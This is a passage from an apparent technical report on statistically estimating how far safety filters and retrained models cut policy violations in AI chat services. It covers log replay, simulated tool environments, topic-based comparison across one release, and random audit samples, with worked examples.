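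Replay is an efficient way to estimate that direct effect. Suppose 94,000 logged conversations contain 47 violations, and the developer runs a new filter over them that blocks 24 of the violations. The estimated reduction in violations is 51%, with a 95% interval of roughly 37% to 65%. A live experiment with 94,000 conversations in each group that found a 50% reduction would have a wider interval, about 18% to 70%, because the violations in the two groups come from different people. Nobody goes without protection in a replay, so the developer can also use it for harms too serious for a holdback. But as Williams and colleagues point out, a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations will probably not appear in a replay of one million.

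Agents that use tools are harder to replay, because a command may depend on files or websites that have since changed, and an untested model should not act on live systems. Williams and colleagues had a second model imitate the tools' responses for about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. At first, a model asked to pick the real session out of a pair chose the imitation only 12% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, almost the 50% expected from guessing, after they gave the imitator aids including the original session, the code as it stood at the time and records of past tool calls.

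Outside researchers can run a weaker version with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. The average forecast from WildChat was off by a factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 for recent private traffic. These WildChat forecasts were right about which of two models would do better 64% of the time.

The study also found that, for the median behaviour, the rate varied more from week to week within a single release than it changed between releases. The reverse was true for the behaviours with the largest variation. Some of the movement within a release came from OpenAI's own adjustments, such as new system prompts (the standing instructions a model receives), so it doesn't only reflect changes in users. But an analyst who compares the week before a launch with the week after could easily mistake an ordinary fluctuation for the effect of a mitigation. Data from more weeks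 before the launch would at least show how large those fluctuations usually are.

### Using uneven improvement within one release

When a developer gives everyone a new model on the same day, there is no comparison group, but some users may feel the change more than others. *Identifying Model Quality Effects on User Engagement* (2026), a paper from Google, uses these differences. If a new version is much better at coding and only slightly better at writing, programmers get a larger improvement than novelists. An event that affects both groups equally, such as an advertising campaign, cannot explain a difference between them.

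The same reasoning could apply to a retrained model that is meant to respond better on one topic. Suppose 1% of conversations on each topic contain a violation, and the new model halves that rate for health but doesn't change it for coding. In the same week, a new jailbreak raises all violation rates by a fifth.

| Users | Conversations about health | Rate before | Rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 80% | 1% | 0.72% |
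| Group B | 20% | 1% | 1.08% |

If the groups are equally large, the overall rate falls from 1% to 0.9%, a cut of 10%. But the rate in group A is now two-thirds of the rate in group B. If x is the factor by which the new model multiplies health violations, then (0.8x + 0.2)/(0.2x + 0.8) = 2/3, so x = 0.5. The jailbreak cancels out of the ratio. Without the jailbreak, the new model would have cut violations across the two groups by 25%.

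The Google paper tested its method on synthetic data with a known effect. The raw estimates were 81% to 88% of the true effect, because a few weeks of data show only roughly how each person uses a model, and this kind of measurement error pulls estimates towards zero. After correction for the error, the estimate was 1.017 times the true effect, with a 95% interval of 0.915 to 1.109. Measuring usage for seven weeks before the release instead of three raised the raw estimate from 78% to 87% of the true effect.

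The analysis should use each person's mix of topics from before the release, because if the new model attracts more health questions, the mix after the release is partly a result of the change. In the synthetic data, an estimate based on current instead of past behaviour recovered only 62% of the effect.

The test shows that the method works when its assumptions hold, much as Karvanen's simulation did for the procedure with do-calculus and imputation, but it doesn't show that they hold in a real service. In the health example, a jailbreak that worked only on medical questions would affect group A most and hide some of the improvement. The paper's outcome was user engagement, which is much more common than violations. An analyst measuring violations would need enough of them in each group to tell a rate of 0.72% from one of 1.08%, and in most services the rates would be much lower. The method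 also doesn't help with a mitigation that affects every topic equally.

### A random audit sample

The designs so far deal mainly with the arrows into the mitigation, while an *audit sample* deals with those into the response indicator. The service selects conversations at random as they begin, and the developer keeps and grades every selected conversation, regardless of any flag, violation or filter setting. The developer also knows the exact probability of selection and does not have to estimate it from a graph.

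The drawback is size. A 2% sample of the running example has 2,000 conversations and about 38 violations.

| Tier and filter | Conversations in the sample | Expected violations |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk, on | 320 | 16 |
| High-risk, off | 80 | 8 |
| Low-risk, on | 320 | 1.6 |
| Low-risk, off | 1,280 | 12.8 |

Back-door adjustment gives the low-risk tier 80% of the weight, so the estimated rate with the filter on depends heavily on whether the sample happens to contain zero, one or two low-risk violations. If every count matched its expected value, the estimate would be the correct 50% cut, but the 95% interval would run from about a 76% cut to about a 5% increase. A sample of nearly 5% would give the developer an 80% chance of detecting the effect.

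Even with the smaller sample, the developer can test the rest of the log by checking whether the ordinary retention rule would have kept each audited conversation. Rule C would have kept about 19 of the 21 audited violations without the filter, but only about 5 of the 18 with it. A gap that wide is very unlikely to be chance. It shows that retention depends on both violations and the filter, which the analyst could not have learned from the retained labels alone.

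As in the earlier API example, the developer can get a more precise estimate by keeping every flagged conversation and a random sample of the rest. If a classifier flags 80% of the 1,920 violations and the developer samples 2% of the unflagged conversations, the standard error of the estimated total is about 140, compared with about 310 for the plain 2% sample. The estimate is valid only if the developer records each conversation's probability of selection and whether the classifier flagged it at the time.

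An audit sample cannot include conversations that the developer has promised not to store, and it loses those that users delete before anyone grades them. Grading conversations soon after they happen reduces the number lost to deletion. For customers with zero data retention, if the contract allows, an automated grader could label each response as the service produces it and add the result to a running total, but nobody could check those labels later.

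A developer can combine an audit with a holdback, so that one random number decides whether the filter is on and another decides which conversations to grade. The graph then has no arrows from users or safety flags into the filter or the grading, apart from those created by the exclusions and deletions above. But detecting a fall from 0.05% to 0.025% takes 94,000 graded conversations per group, so with a 2% audit the experiment would have to cover 4.7 million conversations in each group.
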